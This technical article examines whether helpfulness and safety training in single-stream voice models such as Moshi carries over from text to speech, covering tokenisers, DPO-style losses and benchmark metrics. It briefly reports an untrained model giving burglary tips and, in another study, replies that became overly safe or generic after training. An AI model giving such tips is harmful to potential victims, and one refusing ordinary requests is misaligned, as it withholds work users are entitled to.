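# Whether helpfulness and safety training carries over between text and speech outputs in single-stream voice models

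## How one model writes and speaks, and how preferences are trained into it

A single-stream voice model is a neural network that generates both text and speech with one shared set of weights. Developers start with a language model trained only on text (the backbone) and continue training it until it can also predict speech tokens, which are short codes for slices of sound that a decoder turns back into a voice. They want to preserve the backbone's knowledge, its ability to reason, and the conduct trained into text assistants, such as answering helpfully and declining to assist with a crime. Most of the training behind that conduct uses written text, so it may not carry over to spoken answers.

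*Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* (Wu, Mazaré and colleagues, 2025) includes the start of a conversation with Moshi, a voice model from the laboratory Kyutai. A user asks aloud for the best way to break into someone's house and adds that they are trying to steal something. Moshi with ordinary instruction training offers tips. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it declines and asks whether the user has a different question. The further training applied the preference signal only to the text that Moshi generates alongside its voice, with the speech tokens serving as context, but the model also refuses in speech.

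A single printed example cannot show how often this happens, but there are two possible explanations for it. The speech may have followed the text stream, which now contains a refusal, or the training may have changed the shared weights in a way that makes refusal more likely in the speech tokens themselves. How plausible each explanation is depends on how the model is built.

### From sound to speech tokens

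A language model picks one token at a time from a fixed list, so sound has to be converted into a sequence of tokens before the model can handle it. A neural codec does the conversion. *Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes one named Mimi. Its encoder compresses a waveform of 24,000 samples a second into 12.5 vectors a second, each covering 80 milliseconds of sound. A quantiser compares each vector with a codebook, a learned list of 2,048 vectors, and keeps only the index of the best match. One index is too coarse to rebuild a voice, so Mimi uses eight codebooks and produces eight indices for each 80 milliseconds, or 100 speech tokens a second. The decoder converts the indices back into vectors and then into sound.

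Défossez and colleagues trained the codebook for the first of the eight tokens to imitate a separate speech-understanding network, so that this "semantic" token tracks the linguistic content. The other seven hold acoustic detail, each encoding what the previous one left over. Some voice models do without acoustic tokens. GLM-4-Voice, whose tokeniser several later models reuse, places a quantiser inside a speech recogniser and emits a single token per frame, 12.5 times a second. Such tokens carry little of the speaker's identity, as *TiCo* (2026) explains in a survey of spoken dialogue models, so another generative network has to supply the voice. GLM-4-Voice's tokens carry 175 bits a second, compared with 1,100 for Mimi's.

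Text needs far fewer tokens than speech to represent the same words. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, counted the tokens in about 256,000 transcribed utterances from LibriSpeech, a corpus of read English, and found an average of 3.32 text tokens per second of speech. Speech tokenisers for dialogue models typically run at 12.5 to 50 frames a second, about four to fifteen times the text rate. Codecs built for faithful sound can run even faster. The survey *Discrete Audio Tokens* (2025) lists 75 frames a second for one well-known codec and 160 for another.

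Speech takes more tokens than text because each speech token covers a fixed slice of time, even when a vowel merely continues or the speaker pauses. A text token stands for a word or part of one, however long it takes to say. Lowering the frame rate helps only up to a point, because each token must then carry more information. When Ye and colleagues slowed a tokeniser with a codebook of about 4,000 entries to below 12.5 frames a second, a language model reading its tokens made sharply more transcription errors. With a codebook of 262,000 entries, the same problem appeared at about half that rate. To go lower, they needed a different kind of codebook, with several smaller predictions per frame.

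A ten-second refusal is about 33 tokens as text, but as speech it is 125 tokens with GLM-4-Voice's tokeniser and 1,000 with Mimi. Many of the extra tokens carry little information about the answer. *SPAR-K* (2026), which proposes a way to speed up voice models, cites analyses in which the nearby sound largely determines the next speech token.

### Ways to put text and speech in one network

The interleaved design alternates text and audio tokens in a single sequence. VITA-Audio (Long, Shen and colleagues, 2025), built on a text model with seven billion parameters, settles into a repeating pattern of four text tokens followed by ten audio tokens. In its slowest mode, the backbone generates every token. In faster modes, small add-on modules predict the audio tokens from the backbone's hidden states, the internal vectors it uses to choose its next token.

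In most modes, two of the ten audio tokens only mark where the audio begins and ends. The other eight encode 0.64 seconds of speech, while four text tokens correspond to about 1.2 seconds at the average rate Ye and colleagues measured. The text therefore tends to get further ahead of the voice as the response goes on, and a model that refuses will usually have written the refusal before speaking it.

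Long and colleagues tested how closely VITA-Audio's speech follows its text by hiding text tokens from the model while it generated speech. When the model could see only the text token for the word it was about to pronounce, it still pronounced the word correctly, including a Chinese character whose sound depends on context. When they hid all the text, the output turned into babble, even though the model could still see its earlier speech tokens. They show this with examples and report no error rate, but the effect is stark. At least in VITA-Audio, the speech tokens do not seem to contain a separate plan of what to say.

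Parallel models produce text and speech at the same time steps. At every 80-millisecond step, Moshi's large network, the Temporal Transformer, reads the previous tokens of all streams and produces one vector. A single layer turns that vector into a text token. A much smaller network, the Depth Transformer, then uses the vector and the new text token to predict eight speech tokens one after another. Défossez and colleagues call the text stream the "Inner Monologue". Because there are fewer words than time steps, padding fills about 65% of the text stream's positions in English conversation.

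Moshi also shows that the content comes from whichever stream runs ahead. The same network works as a speech synthesiser when the text is ahead of the audio, and transcribes speech when the audio is ahead. In conversation, Moshi has no offset between the streams, but the text token still comes first within each step.

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes another parallel model, in which text and audio pass through the same lower layers and then through separate heads, each with its own transformer layers. The shared layers and the text head start from the weights of a pretrained text model, while the audio head starts from random values. Training on text tokens alone therefore does not update the weights in Kimi-Audio's audio head or in Moshi's Depth Transformer. It can affect the voice only through the shared layers and the text that the voice follows.

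In parallel generation, text and speech run at very different rates and have to be aligned. Moshi does this by padding its text. *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (2026) instead describes generating a group of speech tokens from each hidden state of the backbone, with speech starting only after a set number of text tokens. Long and colleagues suspect that mixing text and audio representations into one input makes the backbone's language ability harder to preserve than interleaving them does, because its text training included no such mixed inputs. They compare question-answering scores between models that also differ in backbone and training data, so their evidence is suggestive at best.

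*MOSS-Speech* (2025) presents a 36-layer model that can answer in text or in speech, and that produces speech tokens without generating any text along the way. Its design draws on a comparison, in a 28-layer model, of the hidden states for the same sentence in written and spoken form. The two grew more similar through roughly the first ten layers, stayed close through the middle ones and diverged in the last few. The comparison used only five samples, but it informed where to split the new model, in which text and speech share the first 32 layers and each has its own copy of the final four. If a refusal learned in text also appears in such a model's speech, it must have carried over through the shared weights, because there is no text stream for the speech to follow.

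Single-stream models differ from two neighbouring designs, cascades and thinker-talker models. In a cascade, a recogniser transcribes the user, a text model writes the answer and a synthesiser reads it out. *WavChat* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes end-to-end systems from cascades by whether the core language model can itself take in and produce speech representations. A refusal written by a cascade's text model reaches the listener unless the synthesiser garbles it, and training the synthesiser cannot harm the text model. A thinker-talker model is closer to a single network but still generates speech in a separate module. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a Thinker that generates text and a Talker that generates speech tokens, and notes that a safety filter can act on the Thinker's text before the Talker voices it. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026)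 keeps that division. Single-stream models use one network for both outputs, so they lose some of the protection that separate modules provide.

### Four routes through the same model

Users can type or speak to such a model, and it can write or speak back, which gives four routes: text to text, speech to text, text to speech, and speech to speech. *MOSS-Speech* trained all four on the same questions and answers, with an instruction at the start of the conversation to select the route. The burglary request to Moshi used the speech-to-speech route.

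"Speech to text" is ambiguous for models that generate a text stream while speaking. It can mean that the model only writes its answer, or that the model also speaks it and an evaluator reads the text stream. In the second case, the written and spoken versions may not match.

### Training on examples, on pairs and on groups

Developers mostly use three methods to shape answers. The simplest is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They supply an example answer $y^\star$ to a prompt $x$ and adjust the model's weights $\theta$ so that each token of the example becomes more probable, given the tokens before it:

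$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\,y^\star_{<t}\right)
$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns, and training lowers the loss $\mathcal{L}$. Training corrects the model at every token, which makes SFT stable. If the example is a spoken refusal, the model learns both the wording and one particular way of speaking it. SFT has no direct way to mark an answer as bad.

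Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does. Its training data are pairs: a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers and then used reinforcement learning to raise the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the algebra behind it. Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good an answer is, and the developer wants a model that earns high reward without straying far from a fixed starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best such model is

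$$
\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)
$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of straying and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$
r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)
$$

The standard model of preferences assumes that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma\left(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\right)$, where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the difference the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, since both answers share a prompt. Let $g_\theta(y)$ stand for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer above its value in the starting model, $g_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The DPO loss is then

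$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)\right)\right)\right]
$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the training pairs. The loss depends only on how the model's log-probabilities change relative to the reference. As an invented example, suppose the starting model gives the refusal a log-probability of −60 and the burglary tips −50. Before training, the model and the reference assign the same log-probabilities, so the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training moves the refusal to −55 and the tips to −58, the refusal has gained 5 and the tips have lost 8, a margin of 13. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss falls to 0.24.

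During training, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several of the model's answers to one prompt, obtains a score for each, and compares each score with the rest of the group. It makes tokens in better-than-average answers more probable and tokens in worse ones less probable. A cap on each step and a penalty for drifting from the reference model keep the changes small. Every token in an answer receives the same credit. Researchers first used GRPO to improve mathematical reasoning in text, where answers are easy to check. Speech takes more work to score, and Wu and colleagues preferred DPO-style methods for Moshi partly because computing a reward during training would require people to listen to the answers or software to transcribe them.

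### Choosing which tokens carry the preference

All three losses use the log-probability of an answer, and an answer from a voice model contains two kinds of token. The model generates them one by one, so the probability of the whole answer is a product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *WavAlign*, sort the terms by type. For an answer with text tokens $y^T_1,\dots,y^T_L$ and speech tokens $y^S_1,\dots,y^S_M$,

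$$
\log P_\theta\left(y^T,y^S\mid x\right)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta\left(y^T_i\mid c^T_i\right)+\sum_{j=1}^{M}\log P_\theta\left(y^S_j\mid c^S_j\right)
$$

where each $c$ stands for whatever the model has available when it generates that token. In an interleaved model that is the sequence so far; in Moshi it includes the earlier steps of every stream. The designs differ in what goes into $c$, but the split holds for all of them.

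A designer can therefore choose which terms to include in the preference loss. Full-token training includes both sums. Text-token training includes only the text sum in the DPO or GRPO loss, as Wu and colleagues did after early trials with both sums were unstable. The loss could also include only the speech sum. Intermediate weights are possible too. In Moshi's original training, Défossez and colleagues gave the text token as much weight as all the audio tokens of a step combined, and a semantic token a hundred times the weight of an acoustic one.

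The choice matters because the sums are unequal in length. Ten seconds of Moshi's speech contribute 1,000 speech terms and 125 text terms, and most of the text terms are padding. Under full-token DPO, the margin inside the logistic function is a text margin plus a speech margin, and the loss depends only on the total. Two recordings of different answers differ in many details of sound unrelated to burglary. If the model widens the margin by learning those details, the loss shrinks and the text is trained less strongly to refuse. The opposite imbalance can also occur. Chen and colleagues found that text supplied most of the gradient energy in their preference training.

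Leaving the speech terms out of the loss can still change the model's spoken output, because the text terms update the backbone, which also shapes the speech tokens. The spoken output may not improve, though, since the loss doesn't measure whether the speech tokens match the words in the text.

This raises the question of whether training carries over between text and speech. If a model learns from text tokens to write a refusal, does it also speak one, and does it still do so when no text stream guides the voice? If it is trained on speech tokens instead, do its written answers also become more helpful or more cautious, or do they get worse?

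The third concerns the backbone's reasoning, and it arises before any preference training. Teaching a text model to speak means adjusting its weights on a large amount of audio, seven million hours for Moshi, which can erode what the model learned from text. Défossez and colleagues considered this risk serious enough to devote half of Moshi's main speech-training stage to batches of pure text.

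## Measuring whether a behaviour carries over

To test whether refusals learned from text tokens carry over to speech, researchers need to compare checkpoints (saved sets of weights) of the same model from before and after the training, giving both the same requests on all four routes (text or speech in, text or speech out). Comparing two different models can't answer the question, because they may refuse at different rates for reasons unrelated to speech. Testing only after the training isn't enough either, because a model that refuses less often in speech than in text may have done so before the training.

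The typed and spoken versions of a request must also use the same wording. Many test questions contain symbols that a synthesiser cannot pronounce, so *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite the questions in speakable form before converting them to audio. If the typed version keeps a formula that the spoken version spells out, part of any difference in the answers comes from the wording.

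*MiMo-Audio* (2025) applies the four-route design to general knowledge. Its test, SpeechMMLU, has 8,549 multiple-choice questions in 34 subjects from MMLU, an established benchmark for language models. Synthetic voices read the spoken versions. Every route uses the same questions and the same checkpoint. The published results cover only one checkpoint of each model, so they measure gaps between routes but not the effect of a particular round of training.

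### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer gives a voice model preference training on text tokens only, and tests it on 500 factual questions and 500 harmful requests before and after the training.

| Route | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text to text | 70 | 72 | 90 | 98 |
| Speech to text | 64 | 67 | 75 | 92 |
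| Text to speech | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Speech to speech | 52 | 53 | 50 | 62 |

The input gap is the drop in score when the same question is spoken instead of typed and the form of the answer stays the same. Before training, the input gap in accuracy is 6 points for written answers (70 − 64) and 8 for spoken ones (60 − 52). The output gap is the drop in score when the model speaks its answer instead of writing it and the form of the question stays the same. Before training, the output gap in accuracy is 10 points for typed questions (70 − 60) and 12 for spoken ones (64 − 52).

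The same subtraction works for refusals. On spoken requests, written refusals rose by 17 points after training and spoken refusals by 12, from 50% to 62%, so the gain in speech was about 70% of the gain in writing. The gap between written and spoken refusals still grew from 25 points to 30, which on its own would look like a failure to carry over. On typed requests, spoken refusals rose by more than written ones, 10 points against 8, but only because written refusals started at 90% and had little room to rise.

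The accuracy columns help show whether the model has also started refusing ordinary questions. Speech-to-speech accuracy rose by one point, but with 500 questions the margin of error is about four points either way, so this is not evidence of improvement. Before attributing any of the changes to the preference data, the developer would also want a control model that had the same amount of further training without that data.

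The drop in score when both question and answer are in speech may not equal the sum of the drops when only one is. In the SpeechMMLU results, the base version of Step-Audio 2 mini answers 74.1% of questions correctly when both are in text. Its score falls by 6.3 points when only the question is in speech, 10.7 when only the answer is, and 22.3 when both are. The base version of Kimi-Audio scores 0% when the question is in text and the answer is in speech, although blind guessing would give about 25%. This suggests that the model produced no usable answers, so the score is poor evidence of what it knows.

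### Scoring a spoken answer

Evaluators usually have a speech recogniser transcribe the spoken answers and software grade the transcripts. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) first converts spoken mathematics back into notation, so that "f of sixteen equals fifty four" becomes f(16) = 54. GPT-4o then grades the result three times, and the majority verdict counts. A check of the grader, which did not test the speech recogniser, found that its grades agreed with human ones on 97.8% of 1,000 sampled answers, but only 84.3% in science.

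Word error rate (WER), the standard measure of transcription error, is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the reference text. It weights all words equally, but a grade may depend on a single word. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) found that recognisers tend to make their errors on less frequent words. The answer to a factual question is often such a word, perhaps a surname or a place. If the recogniser mistranscribes it, a correct spoken answer counts as wrong, and the output gap looks larger than it is. A language model used as a grader can correct some of these errors from context, but it may also accept a word that the voice model itself mispronounced.

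Refusals mostly consist of common words, but a small error can reverse their meaning. If "I can't help with that" becomes "I can help with that", the word error rate (WER) is 20%, the same as if "that" had become "this". *WER is Unaware* (2025), a paper on medical conversations, describes a scheme that, unlike WER, separates errors in key entities or actions from superficial ones.

Evaluators also differ in how they detect a refusal. VoiceBench looks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so an answer that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions would count as a refusal. If evaluators applied the same rule to transcripts, a garbled apology could count as compliance. *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a Mandarin benchmark for voice models, uses a language model as the judge, partly to catch answers that begin with a refusal and then help.

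The scoring rule can create an output gap. For knowledge questions, *VocalBench-zh* counts a spoken answer as correct only if its phoneme error rate (PER), which is like WER but for units of sound, is below 5%. In an answer of twenty phonemes or fewer, one mismatch is enough to fail. The benchmark's reference cascade scores 64.5% on text and 56.6% on voice. The cascade reads its text answers aloud, so the 7.9-point loss must come from the synthesiser, the recogniser and the strict threshold. Under the same rule, GLM-4-Voice lost 2.3 points, while VocalNet-ML fell from 42.5% to 22.0%. Without the cascade for comparison, a reader could mistake an eight-point loss for damage done by speech training.

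### Benchmarks that grade the text

Two widely used benchmarks avoid transcription by grading the model's text output. Chen and colleagues did this in VoiceBench because some of the assistants they tested could not speak. Comparing typed and spoken requests this way measures an input gap, which can be very large. LLaMA-Omni refused 98.5% of harmful requests when they were typed and 11.4% when they were spoken, but both figures are for its written responses, not its speech.

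OpenAudioBench, released with *Baichuan-Audio* (2025), has a setting labelled speech to speech. The model produces interleaved text and audio, and the evaluators join the pieces of text and grade those. The *Baichuan-Omni-1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses the same method. The *Fun-Audio-Chat Technical Report* (2025) classes both VoiceBench and OpenAudioBench as speech-to-text tests and uses a separate suite, UltraEval-Audio, for speech to speech.

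If a developer trains a model on text tokens and its VoiceBench refusal rate goes up, the model's text has improved, but its speech may not have. The model might write a weaker refusal when it also has to speak, or its speech might not match the text stream. A full test of a single-stream model would therefore record its text-only answer, the text stream it generates while speaking, and a transcript of the speech.

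### Modality Recovery Rate and Voice Reasoning Gap

Some researchers condense the comparison into one number. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models*, define the Modality Recovery Rate (MRR) of a voice model $\pi_\theta$ as

$$
\text{MRR}(\pi_\theta)=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\mathcal{S}(y_{\text{speech}})\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\mathcal{S}(y^{\text{base}}_{\text{text}})\right]}\times 100\%
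$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is a score such as accuracy, $y_{\text{speech}}$ is the voice model's written answer to the spoken question $q$, and $y^{\text{base}}_{\text{text}}$ is the original backbone's answer to the same question in text. Because the denominator belongs to the backbone, the rate mixes the input gap with whatever the backbone lost or gained in later training. Writing $A$ for accuracy makes the two parts visible:

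$$
\frac{A_{\text{speech to text}}}{A_{\text{backbone}}}=\frac{A_{\text{speech to text}}}{A_{\text{text to text}}}\times\frac{A_{\text{text to text}}}{A_{\text{backbone}}}
$$

For Qwen2.5-Omni, the accuracies are 71.3% on spoken questions, 76.2% on typed ones and 77.7% for the backbone. The MRR of 91.8% is the product of 93.6% (spoken relative to typed) and 98.0% (typed relative to the backbone), so most of the shortfall comes from the spoken input. The MRR can exceed 100% while an input gap remains. After the training that Wang and colleagues propose, a model built on Phi-4 reaches 100.45%, since its 79.8% on spoken questions is slightly above the original backbone's 79.4% on typed ones. The trained model scores 83.8% on typed questions, so the input gap is still four points. Because all the answers are text, the MRR doesn't measure the output gap.

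The Voice Reasoning Gap (VRG) of Lin and colleagues does cover spoken answers. For a set of $n$ tasks,

$$
\text{VRG}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(a_i^{\text{text}}-a_i^{\text{voice}}\right)
$$

where $a_i^{\text{text}}$ and $a_i^{\text{voice}}$ are the best achievable accuracies on task $i$ in each form. In practice this often means comparing different models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-realtime, which scored 74.8% and 6.1% on competition mathematics. Lin and colleagues chose separate text models on purpose, reasoning that a voice model remains built for quick replies even when its input is typed. They acknowledge that they therefore can't isolate the effect of speech. The two models may differ in training and in how long they think before answering, as well as in the form of the question and the answer. The "modality gap" in *MiMo-Audio*, which subtracts speech-to-speech accuracy from text-to-text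 accuracy within one checkpoint, avoids the change of model but still combines the input gap with the output gap.

### How closely the voice follows the text stream

Text-speech consistency is the degree to which the words a model speaks match the text it generated for the same answer. *TELEVAL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark centred on spoken Chinese, transcribes each spoken reply, compares it with the text reply and reports one minus the error rate, counted by word in English and by character in Chinese. *VocalBench-zh* converts both versions to pinyin, the romanised spelling of Mandarin, before computing its error rate (PER), so the model isn't penalised when the speech recogniser picks the wrong character for the right sound. The benchmark reports short factual answers and longer conversational answers separately.

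| Model | Li and colleagues: consistency (%) | *VocalBench-zh*: PER, short answers (%) | *VocalBench-zh*: PER, long answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.8 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| LLaMA-Omni2 | 98.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Freeze-Omni | 98.1 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 98.1 | – | – |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97.9 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | 96.7 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 95.7 | 8.1 | 14.2 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 94.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
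| Step-Audio 2 mini | 94.3 | 1.5 | 33.9 |
| Baichuan-Omni-1.5 | 91.3 | 3.5 | 21.3 |
| SpeechGPT-2.0-preview | 83.3 | – | – |
| MiMo-Audio-Instruct | 31.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| VITA-Audio | – | 3.3 | 5.1 |
| VocalNet-ML | – | 8.0 | 1.9 |
| VocalNet2-8B | – | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| VocalNet2-1.7B | – | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Cascade | – | 1.9 | 0.8 |

In most models the speech closely matches the text, but in four it diverges sharply on long answers. Step-Audio 2 mini's error rate rises from 1.5% to 33.9%, and Baichuan-Omni-1.5, MiniCPM-o 2.6 and Qwen3-Omni also get much worse. In the faulty replies the speech repeats phrases, skips passages or breaks off early. Length alone isn't the cause, since many other models and the cascade have lower error rates on long answers than on short ones. The architecture doesn't explain it either. *VocalBench-zh* classes both GLM-4-Voice and the Baichuan-Omni models as generating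 text and speech with a single transformer, yet GLM-4-Voice's error rate stays near 2%. A refusal usually comes in the opening words, so speech that breaks off early would probably still include it, but the user might never hear the advice that follows.

The two benchmarks give very different results for MiMo-Audio-Instruct. Li and colleagues measured a consistency of 31.6%, while its error rate in *VocalBench-zh* is below 4%. Li and colleagues warn that transcription errors also lower consistency scores, but these errors would have to be extraordinarily frequent to explain the gap. Decoding may be part of the reason, since Li and colleagues made the models pick the most probable token at every step, and MiMo-Audio-Instruct's audio also received their lowest quality score. If so, consistency depends on the decoding settings as well as the weights, and tests before and after training have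 to use the same settings.

When a model's speech is highly consistent with its text, the refusal rate measured on the text is a fair estimate of the rate in speech. But the model will speak harmful answers just as accurately. LLaMA-Omni2 had a PER of only 1.9% on long answers, yet it refused just 41% of the harmful requests in *VocalBench-zh*. Consistency also can't show whether having to speak made the text itself worse, because it compares the speech only with the text of the same reply. MOSS-Speech has no text stream, so evaluators have to judge its speech directly.

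Of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested, Qwen2.5-Omni had the most consistent voice but the third-lowest score for safety and morality, 82.9%. MiMo-Audio-Instruct had the highest, 99.4%, but the evaluators computed that score from the model's text, and less than a third of that text matched the transcript of its voice in the same test.

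## Preference training on text tokens and its effect on speech

Wu and colleagues tested Moshi before and after applying preference training to its text stream alone, grading transcripts of what it said aloud. Moshi's refusal to help with a burglary comes from these tests. Average accuracy on three sets of spoken factual questions rose from 36.1% to 39.2%, and the average of two safety scores rose from 70.9% to 77.8%. Training on text tokens therefore changed what the model said in speech. It is less certain that the training taught the model to refuse, because most of the safety gain also appeared when the training pairs only contrasted a reply with silence.

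### From live conversations to preference pairs

Wu and colleagues put Moshi online and let many people talk to it about whatever they liked. They transcribed each user's side of the conversation with a timestamp for every word, then deleted the user's audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, used the transcripts to grade Moshi's replies on helpfulness, safety, factual accuracy, instruction following and tone, and on whether Moshi interrupted the user or failed to respond. Language models can misjudge timing from timestamps, so a program also checked for interruptions and long silences.

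Each reply with a low grade became the rejected reply in a pair, and Mistral Large 2 usually wrote the preferred one. It was instructed to keep replies short, informal and cheerful, and to change as little as possible where the original could be repaired. If Moshi had talked over the user but its words were suitable, the preferred reply used the same words but started after the user had finished. If Moshi had stayed silent, the silence was the rejected reply and Mistral Large 2 wrote an answer from scratch. A synthesiser then converted the new replies to speech in Moshi's voice and recreated the user's turns, placing each word at its original time.

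This produced 154,301 pairs with unique conversation contexts. Of these, 57% had only a timing fault, 20% had only a content fault, and 23% had both. In the timing-only group, 82% of the faults were failures to answer. Wu and colleagues included fewer of these failures in the final training set of 93,490 pairs, so that 73% of the pairs involve a content fault. Unsafe replies are one of several kinds of content fault, and Wu and colleagues do not report how many there were.

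### The loss and the tests

The training used a version of DPO that divides each answer's gain by its length:

$$
\mathcal{L}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\left(\frac{g^T_\theta(y_w)}{|y_w|}-\frac{g^T_\theta(y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right)\right]
$$

Here $g^T_\theta(y)$ is the gain in log-probability for the text tokens alone, and $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Ideally the text probability would average over every way of voicing the answer. That would take too much computation, so the loss conditions on the speech tokens in the training pair.

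Dividing by length stops long answers from dominating. It also keeps a pair's loss from falling too soon, which would weaken that pair's effect on training. In the invented burglary example, the refusal gained 5 and the tips lost 8. If both were ten-second replies with 125 text tokens each, the margin would be 0.104. With $\beta$ at 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues chose, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.68, whereas plain DPO brought it down to 0.24.

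The text tokens include padding, and a silent reply is a long run of padding tokens. A preference pair whose rejected reply is silent therefore trains the model both to write the words of the preferred answer and to write less padding.

Wu and colleagues tested the model by asking it questions in synthesised speech and transcribing its spoken replies with a speech recogniser. The factual questions came from Llama Questions, Web Questions and TriviaQA. For safety, they used ALERT and XSTest. ALERT measures how often replies avoid toxic content across categories such as crime, hate, self-harm and weapons. XSTest mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that sound alarming. The WildGuard classifier labels each XSTest reply as a refusal or as compliance, and a reply is correct if the model refuses an unsafe request or complies with a safe one.

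### Adding speech tokens to the loss

Wu and colleagues compared text-token training with three alternatives. The first two were forms of full-token training. One summed separate preference losses for text and speech, and the other put both kinds of token into a single margin inside the logistic function. The third kept the preference loss on text and added cross-entropy, the loss used in SFT, on the speech tokens.

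| Training | Factual questions, average (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Safety, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 |
| Text-token | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| Full-token, separate losses | 35.3 | 81.6 | 58.2 | 69.9 |
| Full-token, single margin | 35.5 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 69.7 |
| Text-token, plus cross-entropy on speech | 34.3 | 84.3 | 72.2 | 78.3 |

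Both full-token variants score below the starting model on both averages. Wu and colleagues interpret the results more mildly, saying that including the audio tokens lowers factual accuracy but can slightly help safety. Only the cross-entropy variant shows that safety gain, scoring half a point higher on safety than text-token training, while the full-token variants score about eight points lower.

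The shortfall against the starting model is only about one point, though, and on ALERT the full-token variants score slightly higher than it does. XSTest as first published has 450 prompts, which puts the margin of error on a single score at around 4.5 points, so the drop of three or four points on it could be chance. The table gives stronger evidence that adding speech tokens to the preference loss wiped out the gain from the text tokens.

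The variant with a single margin for text and speech did as badly as the variant with a separate text loss. Irrelevant details of sound can weaken the training signal for text only in the first variant, so the speech loss itself seems to have done the harm. Wu and colleagues suggest this happened because they chose the preferred replies for their words and timing, which did not guarantee that those replies also sounded better.

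Work on another model supports this explanation. In *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026) built pairs of spoken replies with identical text, one easier to understand than the other. Preference training on the speech lowered the mismatch between the model's text and its voice from 6.1% of words to 3.3%, which suggests that such training can work when the preference is about the speech itself.

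The learning rates are another possible explanation. Wu and colleagues trained Moshi's Depth Transformer at a rate 200 times higher than the Temporal Transformer's, a difference that matters only when the loss includes speech tokens. The paper does not report tuning the settings separately for each variant, and a lower rate might have improved the results of full-token training.

The cross-entropy variant's safety average rose by 7.4 points, but its factual accuracy fell 1.8 points below the starting model's. Training on the same text preferences can therefore make speech safer without making it more accurate.

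*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) also describes a move to text-token training. DPO on all tokens of its 130-billion-parameter interleaved model caused some of the speech to stop matching the text, so the developers removed the speech tokens from the loss. They give no scores for the two versions, and the DPO model contributes only one eleventh of the final system's averaged weights, so that system's published ratings are weak evidence of DPO's effect.

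Arora and colleagues found that, on a model that writes a text reply before speaking it, text-only DPO gave larger and more stable gains than joint training on text and speech or DPO with an extra SFT loss on speech. They report this comparison in a footnote without figures. They do give figures for text-only DPO: a language-model judge's average rating of the transcribed speech rose from 6.18 to 6.33, and the share of poor replies fell from 10.2% to 7.1%. The judge came from the same model family as the model that labelled the training pairs, which may overstate the improvement. They did not test safety, but they noticed that some replies had become overly safe or generic. In their work on WavAlign, Chen and colleagues compare text-token and full-token training on VITA-Audio and Kimi-Audio.

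### What raised Moshi's safety score

Wu and colleagues also trained Moshi on different subsets of their data, applying the preference loss to text tokens each time. The last column gives the number of words Moshi produces before it reaches 20 padding tokens. This number rises when replies get longer or when the model speaks faster.

| Pairs used in training | Number of pairs | Factual questions, average (%) | ALERT (%) | XSTest (%) | Safety, average (%) | Reply length (words) |
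|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 36.1 | 80.0 | 61.8 | 70.9 | 20.8 |
| Content faults only | 30,045 | 36.7 | 79.9 | 55.4 | 67.7 | 26.5 |
| Interruptions only | 16,177 | 37.2 | 83.1 | 57.1 | 70.1 | 26.1 |
| Silences only | 72,223 | 39.4 | 84.5 | 69.8 | 77.2 | 88.5 |
| Interruptions and silences | 88,400 | 39.6 | 84.3 | 68.9 | 76.6 | 87.0 |
| All unique contexts | 154,301 | 39.8 | 84.2 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 81.2 |
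| Final mix | 93,490 | 39.2 | 85.3 | 70.4 | 77.8 | 51.4 |

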